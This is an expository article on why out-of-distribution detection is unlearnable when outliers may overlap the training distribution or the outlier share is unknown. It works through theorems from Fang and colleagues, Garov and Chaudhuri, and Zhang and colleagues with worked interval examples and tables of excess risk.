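# Why out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned when outliers may overlap the training distribution

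## One overlapping pair with an unknown share of outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than a system's training data. A network that classifies photographs of animals, for example, also assigns an animal to an X-ray image, so engineers add a detector that should flag such inputs, or outliers. The detector usually learns from ordinary data alone, because nobody knows in advance what the outliers will look like. Theorems from 2021 onwards show that no learner can come reliably close to the best possible detector in this way if outliers may overlap the training distribution, which means that some of them may be identical to ordinary inputs.

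Suppose that a detector has to cope with one pair of distributions only. The in-distribution P produced its training data, and the outlier distribution Q produces the test inputs that it should flag. The detector either accepts an input as in-distribution or rejects it, so two numbers describe how well it does: the false-alarm rate F, which is the probability that it rejects an input from P, and the miss rate M, which is the probability that it accepts an input from Q. If a share α of the test inputs comes from Q, its overall error, the α-risk, is

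(1 − α)·F + α·M.

Overlap means, roughly, that P and Q can produce the same inputs. Some error is then unavoidable, because the same input should sometimes be accepted and sometimes rejected. The Bayes error is the smallest α-risk that any detector can reach with full knowledge of P, Q and α. Learning theorists therefore judge a learner by its excess risk, which is its α-risk minus the smallest α-risk available in the class of detectors from which it chooses. A problem is learnable if the excess risk shrinks to zero as the training sample grows. Ordinary classification with noisy labels also has Bayes error, yet it is learnable in this sense. Unavoidable error therefore cannot explain why overlap makes out-of-distribution detection unlearnable. At least for a single pair, the cause is that α is unknown.

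### A straight line cannot follow a bent curve

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that the learner doesn't know α. They define a domain as a pair P and Q together with an outlier share α, and they require a learner to succeed on a whole family of domains. A family is prior-unknown if, whenever it contains a pair P and Q with one outlier share, it also contains the same pair with every other share from 0 up to (but not including) 1. They use this condition because all the training data come from P and so carry no information about α, which could take any value in deployment.

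In a prior-unknown family, learnability is equivalent to a requirement that looks stronger, that a single output of the learner has small excess risk at every α simultaneously (their Theorem 1). This is because the training sample has the same distribution whatever α is, so the learner cannot adapt its output to α.

Now write V(α) for the smallest α-risk available in the class. What Fang and colleagues call the linear condition is the requirement that, for every α,

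V(α) = (1 − α)·inf F + α·inf M,

where each infimum runs over the class on its own. In words, the best single compromise must cost no more than two specialists would, one of them handling P and the other handling Q.

Learnability requires this condition. Suppose a learner succeeds. After n training inputs, its output has a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, both averaged over the random draw of the sample. Neither depends on α, so the learner's average α-risk, (1 − α)f + αm, is a straight line in α. By assumption, this line lies within some ε of V at every α, and ε goes to zero as n grows. V is therefore a limit of straight lines, so it must be a straight line itself.

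At α = 0, V equals inf F by definition. For every α, V(α) is at least α·inf M and at most the α-risk of any detector. As α approaches 1, that risk tends to the detector's miss rate, so V approaches inf M. The linear condition is that V is a straight line with these two endpoints.

For a single pair, the linear condition is also sufficient for learnability (Theorem 2). Take a detector whose α-risk at α = 1/2 is within ε of the best. Under the linear condition, half its excess in F plus half its excess in M is at most ε, so neither excess is more than 2ε. Setting ε = 1/n shows that for every n the class contains a detector within 2/n of the best on both errors. The learner that Fang and colleagues construct outputs this detector after n inputs, whatever those inputs are. It can do so because the family of domains is part of the problem statement, and here the family contains only one pair.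 So when a single pair is unlearnable, the cause cannot be a shortage of data, because even a learner with P and Q written into its code would fail.

The condition grew out of a simulation. In the conference version, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues plotted the α-risk of a free-energy detector, which thresholds a smooth maximum of a network's outputs, at sample sizes of 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000. They compared it with the smallest α-risk available. With a gap between P and Q, the smallest risk was a straight line in α, which the detector's risk, also a straight line, could in principle approach. When P and Q overlapped, the smallest risk was a curve, so no straight line could stay close to it across all α.

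### Why overlap bends the curve

V is the minimum of a set of straight lines, one per detector, so it is either straight or bulges upward. Overlap guarantees that it bulges.

Formally, P and Q overlap if both have positive density on a set of inputs that has positive measure under the reference measure used to define the densities. Lemma 1 of Fang and colleagues shows that if a prior-unknown family contains an overlapping pair, and the class of detectors can bring each error arbitrarily close to zero separately (inf F = 0 and inf M = 0), then the linear condition fails and detection is not learnable.

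The proof uses the set of inputs where both densities are at least 1/m. These sets grow with m and together fill the whole overlap, so for some m the set has positive measure u. Accepting an input in this set adds at least α/m per unit measure to the detector's α-risk, because of the outliers that land there. Rejecting it adds at least (1 − α)/m, because of the ordinary inputs. Every detector's α-risk is therefore at least (u/m) · min(α, 1 − α), which is positive whenever 0 < α < 1. But the linear condition, with both infima at zero, would require V(α) = 0.

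The assumption about the class sounds like a demand for good detectors. It is next to nothing. A detector that accepts everything never raises a false alarm, and a detector that rejects everything never misses an outlier. Any class that contains these two useless detectors satisfies the assumption. (The impossibility theorem over all domains, which comes next, follows from a single pair of this kind.)

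### Two intervals

Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [1/2, 3/2]. The two distributions overlap on [1/2, 1], which has probability 1/2 under each.

Any sensible detector accepts everything below 1/2 and rejects everything above 1, so it only has to choose how much of the shared interval to accept. If it accepts a portion of length c, with c between 0 and 1/2, its two errors are F = 1/2 − c and M = c, which sum to 1/2 for every c. If α is known, the best detector accepts the whole shared interval when α is below 1/2 and rejects all of it when α is above 1/2. The Bayes error is therefore half of the smaller of α and 1 − α, and it reaches its maximum of 1/4 at α = 1/2.

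A learner that doesn't know α has to pick one value of c for all α. The table gives the Bayes error at several values of α and the excess risk of three choices of c.

| α | Bayes error | Excess, accepting all of [1/2, 1] | Excess, accepting half of it | Excess, accepting none of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
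| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| near 1 | near 0 | near 0.50 | near 0.25 | near 0 |

Accepting half of the shared interval keeps the excess risk at or below 1/4 for every α, and no detector has a smaller worst-case excess. Any set of accepted inputs has F + M of at least 1/2, so F or M is at least 1/4. At α = 0 the smallest available risk is zero and the excess equals F. As α approaches 1, the excess approaches M. The worst-case excess is therefore at least 1/4. The same bound holds when the excess is averaged over random training samples, because the averages of F and M also sum to at least 1/2. It holds even when P and Q are known exactly.

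In the table, the Bayes error (second column) and the excess (fourth column) move in opposite directions. The Bayes error is largest at α = 1/2, where the cautious detector has no excess. As α approaches 0 or 1, one of the two sources disappears and the Bayes error vanishes, but the excess reaches its maximum. Learnability is judged by the excess, so in this example the irreducible error doesn't count against the learner, although people sometimes describe the impossibility as "overlap causes irreducible error". The learner fails because it must choose one detector without knowing α, while the Bayes error is a tent-shaped function of α.

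### The worst excess equals the equal-error rate

The 1/4 in the example is also the pair's equal-error rate, the smallest value that a detector can keep both F and M at or below. In general, for any pair P and Q and any class that contains the two trivial detectors, the smallest worst-case excess risk over α equals the equal-error rate.

For any detector, the excess risk at α is the detector's α-risk minus V. The α-risk is linear in α and V is concave, so the excess is convex and is largest at α = 0 or α = 1. At α = 0 the excess is F, because the accept-everything detector has no false alarms and so V is zero. At α = 1 it is M, because the reject-everything detector has no misses and V is again zero. The detector's worst excess is therefore the larger of F and M, and minimizing the worst excess means minimizing the larger of the two errors.

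Randomizing a detector's decisions can matter when distributions put positive probability on single inputs. If P and Q both put all their probability on the same point, a deterministic detector has (F, M) equal to (0, 1) or (1, 0), and only a randomized detector can reach (1/2, 1/2). A learner's excess is an average over its random samples, so the fair comparison allows randomized detectors. Randomization makes no difference when the distributions have densities on an interval, as above.

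The amount of overlap bounds the equal-error rate from both sides. Let s be the integral of the smaller of the two densities, which is 1/2 for the intervals above and 0 if there is no overlap. Rejecting an input adds its density under P to F, and accepting it adds its density under Q to M, so F + M is at least s and the equal-error rate is at least s/2. The detector that accepts wherever P has the larger density has F + M equal to s exactly. Mixing it at random with one of the trivial detectors makes the two errors equal, at a value of at most s/(1 + s). The floor on the learner therefore lies between s/2 and s/(1 + s) when every detector is available.

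The intervals reach the lower limit, and a cluster of outliers in a corner of the ordinary data reaches the upper one. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] again and let Q be uniform on [0, 0.1], so that s = 0.1. A detector that rejects ten elevenths of [0, 0.1] and accepts everything else has F = M = 1/11, about 0.09, and no detector can have both rates below 1/11.

These bounds show that detection can be unlearnable even when an accurate detector exists. Under the definition, detection is either learnable or unlearnable, and any positive s, however small, makes it unlearnable. If s is 0.002, detection is unlearnable in exactly the same sense as for the intervals, yet some detector errs on fewer than one input in five hundred from either source. Whether the theorem matters for an application therefore depends on s, which the theorem does not specify.

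### What changes when the learner has α

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) instead defines α as a fixed number that the learner receives in advance. The argument about straight lines no longer applies, because the learner has to match V only at that value of α. For a single pair with α = 0.1, a learner that outputs the interval [0, 1] has no excess risk.

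They remark that some richer families with overlap are also learnable, but give no example. One such family consists of shifted intervals. Let P be uniform on [t, t + 1] and Q uniform on [t + 1/2, t + 3/2], where t can be any real number and is unknown to the learner, and let α be a given number below 1/2. The learner takes the smallest training input as its estimate of t and accepts the interval of length 1 that starts there. If the estimate is too high by δ, false alarms and misses each rise by at most δ compared with the best detector, so the excess risk is at most δ. The expected gap between t and the smallest of n uniform draws is 1/(n + 1). The same sample size therefore works for every t, which makes the family uniformly learnable, although P and Q overlap by half in each of its domains. If the learner is not given α, its worst-case excess risk over α is at least 1/4 in every one of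 these domains.

In this family, P determines Q. If the same P can come with many different Qs, the learner faces a separate obstacle that knowing α alone does not remove.

In a large class of problems, α makes no difference to whether a learner exists. Call a family realizable if, for each of its domains taken singly, some detector in the class has zero risk. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish three situations: a fixed α that the learner knows, a fixed α that it does not know, and an α that may take any value after the learner has chosen its detector. Their Theorem 11 shows that learnability is equivalent in all three for realizable families. A learner for a given α can be made to work for every α by setting its target α-risk to at most ε times the smaller of α and 1 − α. Then (1 − α)·F is at most (1 − α)·ε, so F is at most ε. M is at most ε by the same reasoning, so the detector's risk is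 at most ε at every outlier share. (The printed proof divides by the smaller of α and 1 − α, but the argument works if it multiplies instead.) This requires more precision from the learner. If α is 0.01 and the goal is ε = 0.05, it has to reach an α-risk of 0.0005.

But overlap is never realizable. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this too, using the same integral as the proof of Lemma 1. They state the proposition for distributions whose supports overlap (the support is the smallest closed set that carries all of a distribution's probability), but their proof uses positive densities on a common set. These conditions differ, since uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [1, 2] share the support point 1, yet a detector can separate them without error. If overlap is defined by densities, the proposition means that their equivalence theorem covers only problems without overlap. The rest of their paper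 assumes realizability, so its positive results do not apply to the intervals either. For overlapping pairs and arbitrary α, they agree with the earlier impossibility result. They judge that learning without realizability and without α is practically impossible except under unrealistic assumptions.

The learner often needs to know less than the exact value of α. For the intervals, it is enough to know whether outliers make up less than half of the traffic. An operator who is sure that they do accepts all of [0, 1] and has no excess at any α below 1/2. Knowing a range for α also helps in general, because the excess of a fixed detector is convex in α and is therefore largest at one end of the range. Suppose that α lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the difficult region for this example. Accepting half of the shared interval then has an excess of at most 0.05, a fifth of the figure when α is completely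 unknown.

### Two ways to do without α

The most common practice avoids the need to know α by fixing one of the errors. Researchers set the detector to accept 95% of inputs from P, then measure its miss rate, the share of outliers it also accepts. This measure is called FPR95. Fang and colleagues attribute the popularity of FPR95 and of ranking measures to α being unknown.

In the example, a detector that accepts [0, 0.95] accepts 95% of P and misses the outliers between 0.5 and 0.95, so its miss rate is 0.45, the lowest possible at this false-alarm rate. Neither rate depends on α, but the detector's α-risk does. It is 0.05 + 0.4α, which exceeds the Bayes error by nearly 0.45 when α is near 1, compared with 0.25 for the cautious detector. Fixing the false-alarm rate leaves the lower bound unchanged. It replaces the question of how close a detector is to the best one for the actual mixture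 with the question of how many outliers it misses at a false-alarm rate the operator has accepted, which is often what the operator wants to know.

The rule also does not specify which 95% of P to accept. A detector that rejects [0, 0.05] also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it misses half of the outliers, while the other detector misses 45%. If it also accepts the region above 1, it misses every outlier, and its false-alarm rate is still 5%. Choosing among these detectors requires knowing or guessing something about Q.

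The other way is to measure α after deployment. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest, as a direction for further work, giving the detector a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs from which to estimate α. This is easy in the example because only outliers fall above 1 and half of them do, so doubling the share of the batch above 1 gives an estimate of α. With α = 0.1 and a batch of 1,000 inputs, about 50 fall above 1, give or take 7, so the estimate is about 0.10 with a standard error of 0.014. A far smaller batch would be enough, since the detector only needs to determine whether α is above or below 1/2.

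The estimate depends on knowing Q, however. Suppose the learner has only P and the batch. It finds that the batch has density 0.9 below 1/2, density 1 on the shared interval, and density 0.1 above 1. The part of the batch that comes from P cannot exceed the whole at any point, so 1 − α is at most 0.9 and α is at least 0.1. A larger α fits the same data if Q can put some probability below 1/2, and even α = 1 fits if Q is the distribution of the whole batch. The batch therefore gives only a lower bound on the outlier share. To find the exact value, the learner must assume that some part of P's support contains no outliers.

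The α-risk may also be the wrong measure for overlapping inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that it makes little sense to predict the source of an input in the overlap, because the source is random even to somebody who has both distributions. A downstream classifier will also treat two identical inputs identically, wherever they came from. They propose requiring instead that the accepted inputs be distributed approximately like P. In the interval example, with α = 0.1 and all of [0, 1] accepted, 47.4% of the accepted inputs fall in the lower half and 52.6% in the upper half, compared with an even split under P. This distortion is mild, although the detector accepts half of the outliers. The proposal is still a sketch without theorems. It also needs some bound on α, since at α = 0.9 the same detector would accept ten times as many inputs from the upper half as from the lower. Still, it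 suggests that some of the harm shown in the theorems comes from scoring the detector on the source of overlapping inputs, which nobody needs to know.

### Neural networks and the usual scores

Lemma 1 applies to any class that can drive each error to zero separately, and it takes no cleverness to check whether the detectors in use belong to such a class. Fang and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect (Theorem 18) for the case of one known class, where the training data carry no labels worth distinguishing. It covers fully connected networks that have one output for "in-distribution" and one for "outlier". It also covers networks whose outputs pass through one of three standard scores and then a threshold:

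- the softmax score, which is the largest of the class probabilities that the network computes;
- the temperature-scaled score, the same quantity after division of all the outputs by a constant;
- the energy score, the smooth maximum from the simulation above.

If a prior-unknown family contains even one domain with overlap, detection is not learnable for any of these.

Fang and colleagues trace the theorem to the fact that inf F and inf M are both zero. Setting all the weights to zero shows this for networks of any width and depth, because the biases alone then determine the outputs and the detector treats all inputs alike. In the two-output network, a large bias on one output makes the detector accept everything, and a large bias on the other makes it reject everything. With the softmax score, the threshold lies between 1/l and 1, where l is the number of outputs. Equal biases give a score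 of 1/l, so the detector rejects all inputs, and one dominant bias gives a score near 1, so it accepts them all. This holds at any temperature. With the energy score, the threshold is positive, and moving the biases together can give any score from very negative to very large, so the detector can again accept everything or reject everything.

This explains why the theorem does not depend on architecture, because a bigger network contains the trivial detectors just as a small one does. It also means that the theorem does not determine which score is best. The energy score may well miss fewer outliers than the softmax score on a particular pair, and an engineer can check this by comparing them at a fixed false-alarm rate. The theorem only rules out that any score comes arbitrarily close to the best network in its class at every outlier share at once.

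### Does a second known class help?

Theorem 18 covers the case of one known class. With several, the detector must also classify each input it accepts, and misclassifications add to its risk. If the known classes themselves overlap, no detector can classify them without error, so the smallest in-distribution risk is no longer zero. The proof of Lemma 1 then fails, because it requires both infima to be zero. From this observation, Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection with several known classes is learnable in some special cases despite overlap. In the 2022 version, they also suggest that practitioners consider multi-class rather than one-class detection where overlap is unavoidable.

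Read literally, the conjecture is true, and a small example proves it. Let P and Q both always produce the same single input. When the input comes from P, its label is 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each. The loss is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong label, 1 for labeling an outlier, 0.4 for rejecting an input from P, and 0 for rejecting an outlier. Giving either label has an expected loss of 0.5 if the input came from P and 1 if it came from Q. Rejecting has a loss of 0.4 if the input came from P and 0 if it came from Q, so it is better in both cases. The smallest α-risk is therefore 0.4·(1 − α), which is linear in α, so the linear condition holds and a learner that always rejects has zero excess risk at every α. The example lies within the terms of the conjecture because P and Q overlap completely and a network with three outputs can produce all three answers (label 1, label 2, and reject).

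This detector is useless because it flags every ordinary input. In a milder version, 90% of P consists of inputs with clear labels, far from anything Q produces. The other 10% are smudges that could belong to either class, and Q produces similar smudges. If rejection incurs a loss of 0.4, the best detector labels the clear inputs and rejects the smudges, and it is also the best detector for P alone and for Q alone. The overlap does no harm because it contains only inputs that a good classifier would reject anyway. This could happen in practice, for instance when the outliers are illegible scans and some of the ordinary documents are illegible too.

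The argument here depends on setting the loss for rejection at 0.4. For several of their positive results on pairs without overlap, Fang and colleagues assume that the loss for naming a wrong known class is never greater than the loss for rejecting the input (Condition 3 in the 2024 paper). The example violates this condition because its loss for a wrong label is 1. The standard zero-one loss, which assigns a loss of 1 to every mistake, satisfies the condition with equality.

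Under that condition, and with every detector available, overlap makes the linear condition fail no matter how many known classes there are. At an input that P and Q share, some known label has probability at least 1/K under P, where K is the number of classes. Choosing that label incurs no loss when it is right and, by the condition, no more loss than rejection when it is wrong. So when the input comes from P, the expected loss is lower than for rejecting by at least 1/K times the loss for a false alarm. When the input comes from Q, rejecting is strictly better. A detector that is nearly optimal for both P and Q would have to both label and reject the shared inputs, so the linear condition fails. This leaves two cases of the conjecture: a loss that penalizes rejection less than a wrong label, or a class of detectors too limited to do better on the shared inputs by labeling them than by rejecting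 them.

The intuition behind the conjecture holds in a weaker form, as a matter of degree. Suppose again that P and Q lie on one input, that K labels are equally likely, and that the loss is zero-one. Rejecting an input from P gives a loss of 1 and the best guess gives an expected loss of 1 − 1/K, so a needless rejection adds only 1/K. Labelling an outlier adds 1. If the detector rejects with probability r, its excess risk is r/K at α = 0 and 1 − r at α = 1. The best r is K/(K + 1), which gives a worst-case excess of 1/(K + 1). This is 1/2 with one known class, 1/3 with two and about 0.09 with ten. This worst-case excess falls as the known classes become more numerous and harder to tell apart, because a needless rejection then adds less loss. Extra classes that the network can tell apart on the shared inputs don't lower it, because rejecting such an input adds as much loss as it did with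 one class. The advice to prefer multi-class detection is therefore sound only when the classifier confuses the known classes on the inputs where outliers fall.

A popular design, in which one component detects outliers and a separate classifier labels the inputs that the detector accepts, can also perform poorly when there are several classes. Garov and Chaudhuri give an example with two equally likely labels, where both classes and the outliers are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and α is 0.4. Each input has a 60% chance of coming from P rather than Q, so the detector accepts all of them. The classifier can then only guess between the two labels. The pipeline errs on every outlier and on half of the ordinary inputs, for a risk of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Rejecting everything has a risk of only 0.6, even though both components are optimal for their own tasks and use the exact value of α. The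 pipeline's risk is 0.1 higher because the detector compares the outliers with both classes combined, while the final answer can be only one class.

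## Every possible outlier distribution at once

Knowing the outlier share α made the shifted intervals learnable, but only because P determined Q in that family. In practice, P rarely determines Q. A network trained on photographs of animals may later receive street signs, X-ray images or corrupted files, and the animal photographs do not indicate which.

In classification, if a class of classifiers is simple enough, a single learner succeeds on every data distribution. Fang and colleagues ask whether the same is possible for out-of-distribution detection. They define the total space as the family of all domains, covering every P, Q and α, and prove that detection is unlearnable there for any class containing two detectors that disagree about whether to accept some input (Theorem 4). The only exceptions are classes whose detectors all accept the same inputs, which leave the learner no decision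 to make about outliers.

### One input is enough for the proof

Suppose one detector accepts an input x and another rejects it. Let P and Q both be the point mass at x, the distribution that always produces x. The first detector never raises a false alarm and the second never misses an outlier, so inf F and inf M are both zero. P and Q overlap completely, so Lemma 1 applies and detection is unlearnable. Accepting x has an α-risk of α and rejecting it has an α-risk of 1 − α, so the smallest available risk is min(α, 1 − α), the same kind of tent as for the two intervals.

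Fang and colleagues use the same domain in their appendix proof. When there are several known classes, they also give P's input the label that the accepting detector assigns to it, so this detector makes no classification error either.

This is an odd example for proving a theorem about all outlier distributions. P and Q are identical, so there is nothing to detect, and the proof doesn't use the rest of the total space. The proof works because α can vary without the learner knowing its value. A learner that knows α can avoid any excess risk by accepting x when α is below 1/2 and rejecting it otherwise.

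If the learner knows α, the theorem is false as stated. A counterexample is the class containing only the two constant detectors, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. Their α-risks are α and 1 − α on every domain, so a learner that picks the detector with the smaller risk is always optimal.

Any class that contains a detector that accepts some inputs and rejects others, along with at least one other detector, is unlearnable over all P and Q for every known α strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses only two inputs and a few cases. Suppose that α = 0.1, all detectors are available, and P produces x with probability 0.95 and y with probability 0.05.

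- If Q always produces y, the best detector accepts only x, and its risk is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Accepting both inputs has a risk of 0.1.
- If Q always produces x, accepting both inputs is best, with a risk of 0.1. Accepting only x has a risk of 0.145.

The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner must accept y with the same probability w in both. Its excess risk is at least 0.055w when Q produces y and 0.045(1 − w) when Q produces x. The best compromise, w = 0.45, leaves an excess of about 0.025 however many training inputs the learner has. In the remaining cases, where the class offers fewer combinations of decisions on x and y, other probabilities for P produce the same kind of conflict. In this version P differs from Q and the learner knows α, so the learner fails because it does not know Q.

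### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a result of this kind for detectors that use a score φ to turn each input into one number and reject the input if that number falls in some chosen range. The score may use the exact density of P, so the result does not depend on estimation error. Unless φ is one-to-one almost everywhere, there is a Q different from P on which the detector does no better than chance, whatever range it rejects.

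The proof moves probability among inputs with the same score φ. If P spreads its probability over several inputs with a given score, those inputs can be split into two groups that both have positive probability. The proof multiplies the density in one group by a constant λ between 0 and 1, then rescales both groups to restore their combined probability. Doing this at a set of scores that has positive probability under P gives a new distribution Q, which differs from P but leaves the distribution of φ unchanged. A rule that uses only φ therefore rejects outliers drawn from Q exactly as often as ordinary inputs, so M = 1 − F.

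Taken alone, the theorem is compatible with a Q that hardly differs from P, because λ can be close to 1. No detector could do much with such a Q. An example by Zhang and colleagues shows that the gap can be much larger. They let P be a standard Gaussian in the plane and use log p(x), the logarithm of P's density, as the score. The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so any rearrangement that preserves distances leaves the score's distribution unchanged. They construct two outlier distributions this way:

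- The quadrant distribution draws a point from P and flips the sign of its second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. All its points have coordinates of the same sign.
- The diagonal distribution draws a point from P and moves it, at the same distance from the origin, onto the line where both coordinates are equal.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the density score misses 95% of the outliers from either distribution. But a detector that rejects points whose coordinates have the same sign catches every outlier from the quadrant distribution, at a false-alarm rate of 1/2. A detector that rejects only points on the diagonal line makes no errors against the diagonal distribution, because P puts zero probability on that line. Any other score computed from the density alone also fails on both distributions, including scores that test whether an input's density is typical of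 P.

The condition on φ rules out scores that keep all the information in the input. If P is a distribution on the real line and φ(x) = x, the only distribution that gives φ the same distribution as P is P itself. Such a score does not help much, because the detector still has to choose which inputs to reject, and every choice fails on some outlier distributions.

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) prove this in a few lines in *GradPCA*, which introduces a detector based on a network's gradients. If α = 1/2, a detector's probability of error is (F + M)/2. For any P and any detector, we can choose a Q that puts no more probability on the rejected inputs than P does. Then 1 − M is at most F, so the probability of error is at least 1/2, which is no better than a coin flip.

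Their statement allows Q = P, which satisfies the requirement trivially. Excluding that case would barely weaken the result. If the detector accepts at least one input, Q can put all its probability on accepted inputs, and then M = 1. If the detector accepts nothing, it errs half the time against every Q. Q = P is necessary only when P always produces the same input and the detector accepts only that input.

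### The smallest guarantee available

These results show that a bad Q exists, but not how much excess risk it causes. If P has no point masses, meaning that no single input has positive probability, the excess risk can be calculated exactly.

We can divide the inputs into N cells, each with probability 1/N under P. Let Q_i be P conditioned on cell i. Picking a cell at random and then drawing from its Q_i is the same as drawing from P, so the average of the N miss rates is the probability that the detector accepts an input from P, which is 1 − F. This also holds when F and M are averaged over training samples, because the training data do not depend on Q. At least one Q_i must therefore have a miss rate of 1 − F or more.

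With Q concentrated on that cell, the learner's α-risk is at least (1 − α)F + α(1 − F). This expression is linear in F and runs from α at F = 0 to 1 − α at F = 1, so it is never below min(α, 1 − α). Meanwhile, a detector that rejects the cell and accepts everything else has no misses and a false-alarm rate of only 1/N, so its α-risk is (1 − α)/N. The learner's excess risk is therefore at least

min(α, 1 − α) − (1 − α)/N.

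N can be as large as we like, so the worst-case excess risk of any learner is at least min(α, 1 − α). This holds at every sample size, even when the learner knows α and P exactly. The two constant detectors have α-risks of α and 1 − α on every domain, so the better one attains the bound. No learner improves on that detector in the worst case, even though it uses no data.

The comparison detector is nearly perfect, so Bayes error cannot explain the loss. When α = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the Bayes error for any one cell is at most 0.0009, but every learner has an excess risk of at least 0.0991 against some cell. The equal-error rate for one of these pairs is 1/1,001, so a learner that knew Q but not α could keep its excess risk at about 0.001 for every α. At α = 0.1, the excess risk from not knowing Q is therefore about a hundred times the excess risk from not knowing α.

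More data does not help either. Suppose a learner accepts every cell that contains at least one training input and rejects the rest. The table gives its error rates with 1,000 cells when all outliers come from one cell. The rates are the same whichever cell that is.

| Training inputs | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Excess risk at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0.393 |
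| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.104 |
| 20,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.099 |

The false-alarm rate and the miss rate sum to 1 in every row, as they do for a detector that ignores the input. The learner sees from the training data that P covers every cell. The learner's excess risk falls toward the lower bound only because it ends up accepting every input.

In the worst case, the common practice of accepting 95% of ordinary inputs does worse than switching the detector off, which gives a risk of 0.10 at α = 0.1. Accepting 95% means a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so some cell has a miss rate of at least 0.95, and the α-risk is at least 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14.

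The assumption about point masses matters when P produces only a few inputs. Suppose α = 0.1 and P is uniform on nine inputs. Rejecting one of them adds 0.9/9 = 0.1 to the risk through false alarms. Accepting it adds at most 0.1 through misses, even if Q produces nothing else. So the detector that accepts exactly these nine inputs is optimal for every Q. Digital images also form a finite set, but a realistic P spreads its probability over so many of them that this exception has no practical use.

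### Which comes first, the detector or the outliers

By the lower bound, every learner has some Q for which its miss rate is at least 1 − F. This Q can differ between learners, because no single Q gives every detector a miss rate that high unless Q = P.

If Q differs from P, some set of inputs B is more probable under Q than under P. A detector that rejects B and accepts everything else has F = P(B) and M = 1 − Q(B). These errors sum to 1 − (Q(B) − P(B)), which is below 1, so the detector beats chance. But the choice of B depends on Q, and the learner has to commit to a detector before it sees any outliers.

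Running many specialized detectors and rejecting any input that one of them rejects does not solve the problem, because their false alarms add up. In the example with 1,000 cells, the detector for each cell has a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and catches every outlier from that cell. Combining ten of them catches every outlier from ten cells and none from the other 990, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01. Combining all 1,000 rejects every input. A combined detector with a false-alarm rate of F covers a share F of the cells, and someone has to decide which ones.

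Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a score that gains against some outlier distributions loses against others, and they conclude that without assumptions on Q no score can be uniformly better than another. This is slightly too strong, because rejecting inputs outside the support of P never causes a false alarm. For every Q, a detector that rejects only these inputs is therefore at least as good as one that accepts everything, and it is strictly better if Q puts any probability outside the support. The trade-off arises inside the support, where rejecting inputs causes false alarms.

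The result also depends on the detector judging one test input at a time. A detector that receives a whole batch can detect that too many inputs fall in one cell. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 cells, a batch of 100 test inputs contains about ten outliers from the bad cell, where P alone would put 0.1 on average, so the batch shows both that there are outliers and where they are. Zhang and colleagues point out that most tests of whether data fit a distribution use a collection of samples, whereas a detector that protects a classifier has to decide on each input as it arrives.

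### Nature does not choose Q to defeat the detector

A natural objection is that these theorems let an adversary pick Q after studying the learner, whereas the street signs that reach an animal classifier were not chosen to fool its detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed partly because they work with "average-case" samples, but leave the idea for future work.

The objection is reasonable in many applications, but not where a person chooses the inputs. Someone who wants to get a forged document past a detector, and can test the detector beforehand, will concentrate on the forgeries it accepts.

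But the adversary matters less to the argument than it seems. All 1,000 cells in the table above are equally bad for the learner, so an adversary doesn't need to search for a weakness. A cell chosen at random still gives the learner a miss rate of 1 − F on average. The proof does need outliers to be able to look like a narrow slice of the ordinary data, and this happens in practice. For example, a surveillance camera that gets stuck may send one ordinary frame over and over. Every frame is a plausible input from P, so a detector that looks at frames one by one has no basis for rejecting it.

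Averaging over outlier distributions instead of taking the worst case requires a prior, which assigns a weight to each Q that might occur. A fixed detector's miss rate is linear in Q, so its average over the prior equals its miss rate against a single distribution Q̄, the mixture of all the Qs weighted by the prior. The average-case problem is therefore the same as the problem with the one pair P and Q̄. When α is also known, the best detector accepts an input whenever (1 − α) times the input's density under P is at least α times its density under Q̄.

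So an average-case guarantee requires as much information as knowing Q. The prior supplies the missing distribution, Q̄, which makes the learner's problem tractable, but the guarantee's usefulness depends on whether Q̄ resembles the outliers that actually occur. If the prior gives equal weight to the 1,000 cells, Q̄ equals P and no detector beats chance on average, but if it puts all its weight outside the support of P, a detector can be perfect on average.

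Many practical detectors already assume a particular Q̄. Rejecting inputs with low density under P, for example, is optimal when Q̄ is uniform over the input space. For images, a uniform Q̄ consists almost entirely of random pixel noise, which is easy to reject and rarely what an operator worries about. Uniformity also depends on how one measures the input. If P has density 2x on the interval from 0 to 1, the rule rejects small x. Recording x⁴ instead of x makes the density highest near 0, so the same rule rejects large x.

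Other detectors compare the density under P with the density under a second model. Zhang and colleagues describe three sources for this second model: perturbed copies of the training data, a general-purpose image compressor, and a broad collection of images. The comparison is optimal if the second model is the true distribution of the outliers. Otherwise, like any score, it loses detection power against some outlier distributions. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing these methods is useful only after researchers agree on which family of outlier distributions matters.

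A detector with a low average miss rate can also fail completely on some sources. If the miss rate averaged over the prior is 5%, sources with a miss rate of 50% or more can still carry up to a tenth of the prior's weight. An operator who will meet many kinds of outliers may accept that, but one who will meet a single kind for a long time, such as the output of one faulty sensor, has more reason to care how much the miss rate varies between sources.

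### How far Q must be restricted

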